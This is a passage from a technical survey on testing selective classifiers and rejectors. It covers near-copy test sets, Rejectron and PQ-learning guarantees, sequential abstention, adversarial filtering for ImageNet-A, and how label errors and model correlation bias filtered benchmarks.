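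A test set with only eight mistakes is too small to rank rejectors, because it cannot distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. It is still enough for the argument against fixed rejectors, which requires only one mistake that the rejector accepts.

The near-copies are also easy to detect because they are so repetitive. Any two copies of the same letter differ in at most two pixels, so a program could find all 24,000 by comparing test images with one another, without recognizing any letters. A conference reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues objected that such images can "very easily be identified" and asked for a harder test. A fixed rejector can't use this cue because it judges each image separately. The test therefore mostly measures whether a system looks at the whole batch.

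A simple control would show whether a batch rejector is detecting mistakes or repetition. The tester could take eight letters that h labels correctly, make 3,000 near-copies of each and add them in the same way. If the rejector refuses these as well, it is detecting repetition. On a social media site, such a rejector could refuse harmless images that people repost thousands of times.

### Whose mistakes they are

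Goldwasser and colleagues show eight examples that the random forest misclassified. They do not state whether they tested SelectiveNet on these eight or on a new set built from SelectiveNet's own mistakes. If they used the forest's mistakes, the result depends on how often one model misclassifies the examples that another got wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how to calculate this. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of inputs that both get wrong is

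p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

This share can never exceed the smaller of the two error rates. With error rates of 10% and 5%, for example, both models are wrong on 0.5% of inputs if their errors are independent, and on at most 5%. Dividing the shared errors by p₁ gives the fraction of the first model's mistakes that the second model repeats. For the forest and the small network in the letter experiment, the formula gives:

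| Relation between their errors | Forest's mistakes that fool the network | Network's mistakes that fool the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 16% | 44% |
| Greatest possible overlap | 36% | 100% |

Gorbett and colleagues report the correlation of 0.25 for the outputs of pairs of language models, so it is only a rough guide for letters. The network looks much more robust to the forest's mistakes than the forest does to the network's, entirely because the network makes fewer mistakes. A test set built from a weak classifier's mistakes will likewise make a strong classifier look more robust than it is.

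Transfer between a forest and a neural network may well be low. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the errors of two convolutional networks, the type that SelectiveNet uses, correlated strongly with each other on images but only weakly with those of other model types. If SelectiveNet was about as accurate as the small network, at most 36% of the forest's mistakes would fool it, or about three in eight on average. But the reported error rate implies that it accepted and mislabelled the copies of roughly five or six of the eight. The result fits better with a test set built from SelectiveNet's own mistakes, though with only eight mistakes, chance could explain the difference.

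Content filters share more of their misses than they would by chance. Yuan and colleagues ran four widely used filters on the advertisements they had found, and each filter missed between 60% and 72%. If the misses had been independent, about 19% of the images would have passed all four, but 35.6% did. A spammer who finds an image that gets past one filter therefore has a good chance of getting past the others.

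When two language models both answer a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing, and more accurate models agreed more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the corresponding rate of agreement was 87%.

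These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how likely a mistake is to transfer. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared wrong answers are still a serious problem for a system that abstains when two models disagree, because it accepts every one of them. Its test set needs to contain mistakes the two models share, since mistakes collected from only one of them would mostly cause disagreement and make the system abstain.

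### Harder versions of the test

The simplest improvement is to use each mistake once. The forest has an error rate of 3.6% and the network 1.3%, so the 24,000 reserved letters should contain about 860 mistakes by the forest and 310 by the network. If a rejector accepts about 30% of mistakes, an estimate of that rate from 860 mistakes has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

Distinct mistakes are also much harder to reject without rejecting ordinary letters. Refusing eight odd-looking letters and everything nearly identical to them means also refusing about 0.03% of ordinary letters, but refusing all of the forest's mistakes means refusing at least 3.6%. However, a set of distinct mistakes no longer represents a spammer who reuses one image. It will also include any wrongly labelled letters, since a correct answer to one counts as a mistake.

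A tester can get more distinct mistakes by altering each image separately. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) did this with photographs of traffic signs, using two standard attacks and test sets that were half ordinary and half altered. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's error, within a fixed limit, while the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that changes the classifier's label. According to a later version of the study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021), the classifier was right on 3.66% of images under PGD and on none under Carlini–Wagner, so it misclassified nearly every altered image.

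Chen and colleagues tested URejectron, a method from Goldwasser and colleagues that learns to tell test inputs from training inputs, on these sets. It worked as intended on the PGD images but failed to reject Carlini–Wagner images, which caused many errors. It also rejected every image in a set with harmless changes, such as slightly higher brightness, even though the classifier could label them correctly. URejectron rejected images based on how visibly they differed from the training data, which was a poor guide to whether their labels were wrong.

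Another option is to include only inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the rejector accepts. The reviewer of Goldwasser and colleagues' paper argued for this, reasoning that an attacker who can inspect h could probably inspect the rejector too. The system that supplied these mistakes gets all of them wrong by construction, so the set is useful mainly for checking whether a later version still makes them. It can also help to compare two systems, provided the tester collects mistakes from both and runs each system on the other's.

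Good rejectors make these sets hard to collect. If only 0.02% of ordinary inputs are accepted mistakes, finding 300 of them takes about 1.5 million labelled inputs. Testers may then have to generate variations after all, but with changes larger than one pixel. The same reviewer suggested blending pairs of misclassified images. The forest's roughly 860 mistakes would give about 46,000 pairs of the same letter. But h may label a blend correctly, and a blend of two letters may be illegible or have doubled strokes that make it easy to spot, so testers would have to run h on every blend and have people check the labels.

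Ordinary image edits need the same check. Yuan and colleagues applied five kinds of alteration at four strengths to 250 explicit images. Rotating an image by 45 degrees made it much harder for two filters to detect, but rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees did not.

The number of originals limits how much a tester can learn from the set about mistakes in general, no matter how they make the variants. Results should therefore include both the average over all variants and the share of originals with at least one variant that the system accepts and mislabels. The share matters because a spammer needs only one variant to get through, and it can be much higher than the average. If each original had 20 variants, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through, the average would be 10%, but at least one variant would get through for 88% of the originals.

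## Rejectors that see the unlabelled test set first

A batch rejector receives the whole test set, without labels, before it decides what to refuse, so it can detect that nearly the same letter has arrived 3,000 times. This is the transductive setting, and it suits any system that processes inputs in batches. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a platform that has to classify images immediately can still run a batch rejector every night and flag suspicious images for a person to review. They also note that a classifier trained before 2019 might not flag any single COVID-19 lung scan as unusual, but a sudden increase in similar scans would be suspicious.

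### Crowded gaps on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues explain the idea with intervals. The correct label is positive inside some unknown interval on a line and negative everywhere else. Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and only 4, 5 and 6 are positive. The interval must begin between 3 and 4 and end between 6 and 7. A rejector that refuses inputs in those two gaps and answers everywhere else makes no mistakes on any test inputs, and it doesn't need to see the batch.

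Suppose all ten training inputs are negative, so the interval could lie in any gap between them. A fixed rejector has no good option. If it answers "negative" in every gap, an attacker who knows the interval can put the whole test set inside it and cause 100% error. If it refuses every gap, it refuses practically all future inputs from P, because they nearly always fall between training points.

A rejector that sees the whole test batch can solve this problem. Suppose 12 of 20 test inputs fall between the training points 7 and 8, and no other gap between neighbouring training points holds more than two. The rejector can refuse those 12, even though none looks unusual on its own, and answer "negative" for the rest. It then makes at most two mistakes, because the positive interval contains no training point and so fits inside a single gap.

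When the training set is large, refusing a gap excludes few ordinary inputs. With 1,000 training inputs, an average gap contains about 0.1% of P. If the rejector allows up to 31 mistakes in a test set of 1,000, it refuses only gaps that contain at least 32 test inputs, of which there can be at most 31. The error is then at most 3.1%, and the rejector refuses about 3.1% of ordinary inputs, or about 14% if the attacker concentrates test inputs in the widest gaps. Allowing fewer mistakes means refusing more gaps. If we ignore the attacker's choice of gaps, the error rate and the refusal rate on ordinary inputs balance at about 1/√n, where n is the number of training inputs. The same square root appears in the general theory.

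### PQ learning and Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general goal PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs to answer. For any P and Q, and any correct rule f from a known class C, it must achieve

(share of P that it rejects) + (share of Q that it accepts and gets wrong) ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The running time and the number of inputs may grow only polynomially as ε and δ shrink.

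The definition limits refusals on P rather than Q because Q might contain nothing familiar, so no learner can guarantee few refusals there. It measures error as a share of all inputs from Q, including refused ones, so the selective error, which is the share of accepted inputs that are misclassified, can be much higher.

Rejectron is their algorithm for PQ learning with two classes:

1. Train h on the labelled training inputs, choosing the rule in C with the fewest mistakes.
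2. Search C for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, reject every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label whatever remains.

In the example with ten negative training inputs, h labels everything negative. A classifier that labels only an interval inside the crowded gap positive agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees on 12 of the 20 test inputs, so Rejectron rejects inputs in that interval. After that, no candidate disagrees with h on more than two test inputs, so with ε = 10% the algorithm stops.

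Ordinary training software can carry out step 2 on an artificial dataset that contains n + 1 copies of each training input with h's label and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite of h's label. Each training input on which c disagrees with h adds n + 1 mistakes, more than c could avoid on all n test inputs, so the c with the fewest mistakes agrees with h on every training input.

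When Rejectron stops, the accepted inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the test set. The correct rule f belongs to C and agrees with h on the training inputs, so f is a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong on a larger share, Rejectron could have picked f and would not have stopped. This holds however an attacker chose the test set. Refusals on P also stay low. Rejectron never rejects a training input, and it runs for at most 1/ε rounds because each round removes more than a share ε of the test set. A rule built from so few classifiers is unlikely to accept every training input and still reject many fresh inputs from the same distribution.

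### How strong the guarantee is

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of the class C, which is the largest number of points that rules in C can label in every possible way. For intervals, d = 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most ε\* of P and makes errors on at most 2ε\* of Q, where

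ε\* = √(8d ln 2n / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For intervals with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.0442 and the second is 0.0005. Rejectron therefore rejects at most about 4.5% of P and makes errors on at most 8.9% of Q. If the test inputs came from P, a similar bound would limit the error to 0.08% with no rejections, so protection against every possible Q means accepting a much looser error bound and some rejections. Reducing ε\* to 1% takes about 2.5 million labelled inputs.

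A companion theorem covers an attacker who sees the training data, h and a fresh set of ordinary inputs, and may replace any of those inputs with anything. With the same numbers, Rejectron makes errors on at most 2.7% of the altered test set and would reject at most 2.7% of the original inputs. These limits are lower because they apply only to that batch, not to future inputs.

The guarantee is vacuous for complex classifiers. With 56,000 training inputs, as in the EMNIST experiment, ε\* exceeds 100% once d is above about 600, and even a small neural network can fit far more than 600 arbitrary labels. Any evidence that batch rejectors work with neural networks is therefore experimental.

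Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat the √(d/n) rate in general. In their construction, with n = 100,000 and d = 2, the inputs are whole numbers, P is uniform from 1 to 800,000 and Q is uniform from 1 to 1,265. The correct label is 1 for two unknown numbers in Q's range and 0 for all others. The training set contains about 12% of the numbers. On the numbers in Q's range that are missing from it, the learner can refuse, which rejects about 0.14% of P, or answer 0, which causes errors on about 0.14% of Q. Extra unlabelled inputs don't help, because they don't reveal which two numbers have label 1. The guarantee allows a total loss of 13.4% for the same n and d. The two bounds have the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, but their constants are far apart.

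Small test batches also limit a rejector. In the version with an attacker, the lower bound is √(d/min(m, n)) for m test inputs and n training examples, so more training data can't make up for a small batch.

The theory assumes that some rule in C is exactly right, that correct labels do not change between training and testing, and that the batch is available before the rejector must decide. Even slight violations of the first assumption greatly weaken the guarantees. If the best rule in C is wrong on 1% of the inputs in both training and test data, no learner can guarantee a combined error and refusal rate below 3.5%. Rejectron's guarantee then allows 30% error and 57% refusals, even with unlimited data.

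### URejectron and the one-step distinguisher

URejectron is a version of Rejectron that ignores the training labels. It searches for two classifiers in C that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, rejects the test inputs where they differ, and repeats. Since it doesn't use labels, it works with any number of classes and with any separately trained h. However, the search is harder, and URejectron rejects some inputs needlessly. In the interval example where 4, 5 and 6 are positive, every point between 4 and 5 must also be positive. But the intervals from 4 to 4.1 and from 4 to 4.9 agree on all ten training inputs, so URejectron would reject test inputs between 4.1 and 4.9 if there were many of them.

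In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues simplified this to a single step, training one distinguisher and rejecting whatever looked most like a test input. They report that, on both EMNIST test sets, a suitable threshold gave few refusals on P and few errors on the accepted test letters. However, measuring those errors requires test labels, which aren't available in real use. Without them, a user can only choose a refusal rate on held-out inputs from P, without knowing whether the errors fall too.

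A plain distinguisher can fail even with unlimited data. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give an example with four points in the plane: u, −u, v and −v. The training data contain only u and −u, while the test data contain all four. Every rule in the class labels one side of a line through the origin positive. The labels of u and −u do not determine those of v and −v, so a rejector should refuse v and −v. But no line through the origin can separate the two pairs, because opposite points fall on opposite sides.

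Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, solves this by first splitting the inputs by predicted label. Among the inputs that the classifier labels positive, only one point from each pair remains, and a line can separate them. On each half, the algorithm repeatedly trains a distinguisher that raises almost no false alarms on P, and rejects the inputs that the distinguisher assigns to Q. Kalai and Kanade note that standard classifiers can serve as the distinguisher if false alarms carry a heavy penalty. The change would be easy to make to the one-step method.

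Kalai and Kanade also showed that PQ learning is computationally as hard as "reliable learning", in which the training labels are noisy and the learner must avoid one kind of mistake almost completely. PQ learning can therefore be hard even for simple rules such as conjunctions, which are positive when every feature on some list is present. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also solve the problem of learning DNF formulas, which are ORs of conjunctions. Klivans, Patel and colleagues, in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (May 2026), still described that problem as open.

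### Refusing the whole test set

Another option is to accept or refuse a test set as a whole. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan require such a learner to have error at most ε on Q if it accepts, and to accept if Q equals P. They found efficient algorithms for several classes of rules when the training data follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) had already used Rejectron as the basis for a statistical test of whether a shift is harmful.

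*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) points out that the earlier algorithms, which accept or refuse a test set as a whole, could refuse one whose total variation distance from P was much smaller than ε. Its tolerant versions accept shifts of roughly size ε. The paper also gives the first PQ learners that run efficiently on inputs with many features, again for standard training distributions. These learners look for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test set than under P. Nearly all the test inputs where the polynomial takes extreme values must then have come from a distribution other than P, so the algorithm removes them and searches again.

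*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) improved this by comparing the two sets separately for inputs that the classifier labels positive and inputs it labels negative, much as Slice-and-Dice does. The method is far faster for DNF formulas when the training inputs are uniformly distributed. It also handles noisy labels better. When the best rule is wrong on 1% of both training and test data, the method's guarantee allows about 15% error with 14% refusals, roughly half of Rejectron's error limit and a quarter of its refusal limit. But the guarantee requires a well-behaved training distribution, whereas Rejectron's holds for any training distribution.

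Without such assumptions, refusing whole test sets is no easier computationally than refusing single inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved this by turning a whole-set learner into a PQ learner. When the whole-set learner refuses a test set, it has detected a difference from the training data, which yields a weak distinguisher for single inputs. The proof uses these distinguishers to divide the inputs into regions. In regions where the whole-set learner accepts, its classifier is reliable. The PQ learner refuses regions that contain almost only test inputs, and it can assign any label in regions that contain almost only training inputs, since few test inputs fall there. The proof extends the DNF barrier to whole-set refusal, even for rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. For those rules, a learner can avoid the barrier if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before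 it sees the test set.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must respond to each input before the next one arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) models this as a stream of ordinary inputs from P into which an attacker can insert any number of others. The learner is not told which are which. It is penalized for every wrong answer but only for refusals on ordinary inputs, and it receives the correct label after each round. An example is a processor that guesses which way a program will branch. A wrong guess wastes work, while waiting loses only the time a right guess would have saved.

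The revealed labels make up for the missing batch. Once the learner has seen the correct label for an input, it can answer exact copies correctly, so an attacker can't profit from repeating one mistake. The best current guarantees come from Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. When the learner knows P, its algorithm keeps track of all the rules that fit the labels so far. It refuses if both possible labels for the next input would leave many rules standing, and otherwise gives the label that would leave more. Each mistake then eliminates a fixed fraction, in a suitably weighted count. Over T rounds,

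mistakes ≤ d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3) and expected refusals on ordinary inputs ≤ 2T/β,

where the designer chooses β. For d = 2 and T = β = 100,000, this allows at most 80 mistakes and an average of two refusals of ordinary inputs, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

Learners that do not know P do much worse. If the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance, the best balance is about √(dT) mistakes and as many refusals on ordinary inputs. With the same values as before, that is about 450 of each, ignoring constant factors. The best earlier guarantee grew as T^(3/4), or about 5,600. Dividing the new rate by T gives √(d/T), which has the same form as the limit for batches. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to programs that imitate an expert's actions, where abstaining means handing control back to the expert.

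### Attacks on classifiers that retrain on the batch

The guarantees improve if an attacker can change each input only slightly. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that use the unlabelled test set to choose the classifier itself and then refuse any input close to its decision boundary. If some classifier remains correct under all changes up to size 2r, seeing the test set is enough to protect against attacks of size r, and adding rejection extends this protection to attacks of size 3r. The error limit also shrinks in proportion to d/n, much faster than √(d/n). However, the theoretical algorithm returns nothing if it fails to find a classifier that meets its conditions.

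When a classifier retrains on the attacked images, changes that fooled the old classifier may not fool the new one. In GMSA, an attack from Chen and colleagues, the attacker therefore imitates the retraining, collects the resulting classifiers and looks for changes that fool all of them. Palumbo and colleagues write that Goldwasser and colleagues' method did badly under GMSA. URejectron had already failed on Carlini–Wagner images, which are not designed to evade a rejector.

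Palumbo and colleagues extended the attack to cover rejection and tested a practical version of their defence on CIFAR-10. It reached 73.9% robust accuracy, against 66.6% for the best earlier result. But the comparison favours their defence, because their score counts refusing an altered image as a success, while the earlier classifier could succeed only by labelling the image correctly.

### Testing a batch rejector

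A test report should state whether the rejector has access to the unlabelled test batch, how large the batch is, and whether correct labels arrive later. A fixed rejector and a batch rejector perform different tasks, even on the same test images.

Changing the share of hard inputs in the test set alters a fixed rejector's selective error but not its decision on any single input. With a batch rejector, it can also change whether a given input is accepted. The table assumes that h mislabels every hard input, that the fixed rejector accepts them all, and that Rejectron runs with ε = 5%.

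| Hard inputs as a share of the batch | Hard inputs that the fixed rejector accepts | Most hard inputs that Rejectron can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | 25% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 100% | 100% |

Half the inputs in the EMNIST test sets were hard, and a batch rejector has the greatest advantage at that share. An attacker who knows ε can keep the share of hard inputs below it. With a daily batch of 100,000 images, Rejectron's guarantee would allow 5,000 accepted copies of one mistake every day. Testers should therefore keep the batch size fixed, repeat the test with different shares of hard inputs, such as 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and plot the fraction of hard inputs that the rejector accepts at each share. They should test a one-step distinguisher the same way, because a smaller share of hard inputs gives it fewer examples to learn from.

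Testers should also keep some hard inputs and all their near-copies out of the unlabelled batch, then run the finished rejector on them. PQ learning is meant to give low error on future inputs from Q, but a flexible distinguisher can memorise the batch it trained on.

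## Filtering large collections for inputs that models get wrong

The repeated mistakes in the EMNIST test came from only eight letters. A tester who wants thousands of distinct mistakes can run a classifier over a huge collection of real inputs and keep only those it gets wrong. This is usually called adversarial filtering.

### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used adversarial filtering to build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that fool ImageNet classifiers. They worked in five steps:

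1. Choose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out rare, abstract and overlapping ones, so that confusing any two would be a plain mistake.
2. Download photographs of those classes from iNaturalist and Flickr, relying on labels and tags that users had supplied.
3. Run two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. Delete the photograph if any crop gets the right label, or if either network gives the correct class a probability above 15%.
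4. Keep at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx.
5. Have people pick good-quality photographs that clearly show one class.

ImageNet-A doesn't use images from search engines, which rank results with neural networks and might have hidden the photographs that models get wrong. Of 81,413 downloaded dragonfly images, a first filter kept 8,925. The shortlist had 1,452, and people chose 80 of them, although hundreds more would have qualified. Because people picked the images by hand and the number showing each confusion was capped, ImageNet-A can't be used to estimate how common each mistake is.

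Other networks also misclassified most of the chosen images. A ResNeXt-50 trained on the 200 classes correctly classified 89.2% of ordinary test images but only 1.3% of ImageNet-A. Training on images with altered textures raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A only to 2.1%. Some mistakes came from colour or background. For example, a network labelled a photo of a dragonfly near a yellow shovel as a banana.

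Newer models now classify most of ImageNet-A correctly. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for a model with about two billion parameters. The model was not trained on ImageNet's own labels and chose the class name that best matched each image. The smallest version scored 62.4%, against 78.4% on ordinary ImageNet, so the set is still hard for small models. ImageNet-A also separates models that score similarly on ordinary ImageNet. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large image encoders by training a simple classifier on top of each. Those trained with few or no human labels scored between 84.8% and 89.3% on ordinary ImageNet, but between 56.5% and 89.0% on ImageNet-A.

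### What confidence-based rejection achieved

Hendrycks and colleagues also let classifiers abstain when their softmax confidence was low, and measured accuracy at each coverage level. Larger networks did better, as did networks with an attention mechanism called Squeeze-and-Excitation. But these changes also raised accuracy without abstention, in one case by roughly ten percentage points, which alone raises accuracy at every coverage level. ResNet-50 classified only 2.2% of the images correctly, so even a perfect rejector could not raise its accuracy above 22% at 10% coverage.

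Calibration results on filtered sets can also mislead, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier looks badly overconfident on a set of its own mistakes. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence. If such a classifier gives 90% confidence to 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong, a filter that keeps only its mistakes keeps those 100, on which its confidence is 90% and its accuracy is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues found a candle that a network called a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, which shows that very confident mistakes exist but not that they are frequent. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that recent image models were well calibrated on data that testers had not filtered against them, even after the data had shifted.

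In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) tested rejectors on a mix of ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet images. Their classifier was a version of CLIP, which compares an image with written class names. They rescaled AURC so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means refusing at random.

| Confidence score | Ordinary ImageNet | Mixture with ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.542 | 0.179 |
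| Closeness to training images | 0.643 | 0.219 |
| Gap between the top two raw scores | 0.246 | 0.108 |
| Closeness to training images it got right, compared with those it got wrong | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| The last two combined | 0.187 | 0.093 |

On the mixture, the softmax score closed about 82% of the gap between random refusal and a perfect ranking, and the best combination closed about 91%. Distance worked much better when the rejector also used the classifier's known mistakes. The energy score, which pools the raw scores of all classes, reached 1.2, which is worse than refusing at random.

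Every score in the table looks better on the mixture, which is supposed to be harder, than on ordinary ImageNet. This is probably in part because CLIP had only ImageNet-A's 200 distinct classes to choose from for the mixture, but all 1,000 classes for ordinary ImageNet. The published figures also imply that CLIP got only about 10% of the mixture wrong. They don't show what share of its mistakes on ImageNet-A a given threshold would accept, which is what someone testing a rejector most needs to know.

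*Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach* (2022) compares systems that would otherwise answer different images. It uses one rejector to select images from ImageNet-A and scores every classifier on that selection. The paper's rejector raised the accuracy of all the classifiers, and the paper's classifier was still the most accurate on the shared images. Testers can use this method to measure improvements in the classifier and the rejector separately.

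### Mistakes and accepted mistakes

The filter behind ImageNet-A checks the probability of the correct class but not the highest probability, which a softmax rejector compares with its threshold. Suppose a network gives one photograph 95% for a wrong class and 1% for the correct class. It gives another 20% for a wrong class and 14% for the correct class, with the rest spread over many classes. Both photographs pass the filter, but a rejector with a threshold of 80% accepts the wrong prediction on the first and abstains on the second.

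A set of mistakes can therefore be very hard for a classifier but easy for its rejector. If most of the images resemble the second photograph, low selective error on a mixture that includes them shows only that the rejector can detect low-confidence answers. Keeping only the mistakes that the rejector accepts removes inputs that are easy to refuse, but the resulting set depends on one rejector and one threshold. For example, raising the threshold from 80% to 96% would make the system refuse the first photograph too.

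Testers can avoid committing to a threshold by keeping all the mistakes and recording the filtering model's confidence in each. Anyone can then pick out the accepted mistakes at any threshold and see how acceptance changes as the threshold moves.

### How filtering collects wrong labels

A filter compares the classifier's answer with a recorded label, so it also keeps images that the classifier labels correctly but the record does not. Suppose a share w of the recorded labels is wrong, and the classifier errs on a share e of the correctly labelled inputs. If it never reproduces a wrong label, then

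share of apparent mistakes that are mislabelled = w / (w + (1 − w)e).

Selecting inputs where the classifier disagrees with the label also selects inputs whose labels are wrong. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong, the classifier disagrees with all of them, and it misclassifies 2% of the correctly labeled inputs. Then 34% of the selected inputs are mislabeled. If the classifier's error rate falls to 0.5%, that share rises to 67%, because the classifier makes fewer real mistakes but disagrees with just as many wrong labels.

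A label error rate of 1% is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets, using an algorithm to flag suspect labels and people to check them. Correcting these errors did not change how models ranked on the full test sets, but the same errors make up a much larger share of a filtered set. With w = 3.3% and e = 2%, 63% of apparent mistakes would be mislabelled inputs.

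Audits of real mistakes have found similar proportions. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every mistake that a few top models made on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per image. The best models were more than 97% accurate, and nearly half of their supposed mistakes were actually correct. Missing or wrong labels on about 1.5% of the images would be enough to produce that result. The reviewers judged another 40% to be obviously wrong, so filtering does find real failures.

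*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 difficult images from ImageNet and other sources. For the five most accurate of 103 models, 42% to 48% of the errors fell on images that the audit flagged as mislabelled. The flags came from a relabelling of ImageNet for about half of the images and from the agreement of two judges for the rest, so some may be wrong.

Filtering for accepted mistakes further increases the concentration of mislabelled inputs, because a classifier tends to be confident when it is right, and it is often right about a mislabelled image. The table assumes that 1% of labels are wrong, that each classifier errs on 2% of correctly labelled inputs, and that rejectors accept 80% of correct answers, including those that the recorded labels mark as wrong. For pairs of classifiers, it assumes that their errors have a correlation of 0.25.

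| Which inputs the filter keeps | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|
| One classifier is wrong | 34% |
| One classifier is wrong, and a rejector that accepts 30% of real mistakes accepts the answer | 57% |
| One classifier is wrong, and a rejector that accepts 10% of real mistakes accepts the answer | 80% |
| Two classifiers are both wrong | 66% |
| At least one of two classifiers is wrong | 23% |

As a rejector improves, mislabelled images make up a larger share of its apparent failures. Mislabelled images may be more ambiguous than others. If so, rejectors would accept fewer of them, and the second and third figures would be lower.

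Wrong labels also make rejectors look more similar than they are. If 34% of a set is mislabelled, a rejector that accepts 30% of real mistakes appears to accept 47%, and one that accepts 10% appears to accept 33%. The first accepts three times as many real mistakes as the second, but on this set it appears to accept only 1.4 times as many.

As models improve, wrong labels can also account for a growing share of their apparent errors on an old filtered set. A model with 92.6% accuracy disagrees with the label on about 555 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 images. If 2% of the set's labels were wrong, they could account for 150 of those disagreements, or 27%.

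### Bias against the filtering model

A test set made only of one model's mistakes is biased against that model and, to a lesser degree, against its relatives. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of ordinary inputs, and a tester keeps only the inputs that model A gets wrong. Model A's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with those of model B, a close relative, and 0.25 with those of model C, a more distant one. By the formula for shared errors that Gorbett and colleagues set out, B repeats 64% of A's mistakes and C repeats 32.5%. On the filtered set, A scores 0%, B 36% and C 67.5%, although all three are equally accurate on ordinary inputs.

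ImageNet-A seems to be especially hard for the kind of model used to filter it. ResNet-50 is far more accurate on ordinary ImageNet than AlexNet, a network from 2012, but on ImageNet-A ResNet-50 scored 2.2% and AlexNet 1.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered with a small ensemble of two classifiers, but both were ResNet-50s and so probably shared many weaknesses.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the bias with 18 language models and four tasks. They used the filtering algorithm AFLite, which turns each example into features from one model, then trains many weak classifiers on random parts of the training data. It removes the test examples that most of the weak classifiers get right, then repeats this on the rest. For most filtering models, the first round removed more than half of the test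 examples.

When Phang and colleagues filtered test sets with one model and then ranked 18 models on the result, versions of the filtering model never rose in rank, and all but the weakest of them, which had little room to fall, dropped several places. The order of the other models also depended on which model was used for filtering. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. When scores are that close together, a few examples can change the ranking.

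Stronger filtering models also selected examples on which people disagreed more, while agreement on easy examples was very high. In two of the tasks, five people had labelled each example, and three matching votes were enough to set the label. The selected examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these cases. The difference matters for an abstaining classifier because refusing an ambiguous example may be the right response.

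### Hard for models, easy for people

Human answers help to separate difficult inputs from bad ones. If people reliably answer a question that models get wrong, the question probably has a clear answer and a correct label. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turned this into a measure called AdvScore. They start with item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that a person or model answers correctly is

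p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β − θ))),

where β is the skill of the person or model and θ is the difficulty of the question. The number γ describes how sharply the question separates higher from lower skill. The method estimates all three from a table of who answered which questions correctly.

For each question, μ is the probability of a correct answer for people of above-average skill minus that for models of above-average skill. A second quantity, δ, measures how much the probabilities vary among the most skilled people, and κ rewards questions that separate skill levels. With this model of answers, κ simplifies to 1 − exp(−γ). The score is

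AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ).

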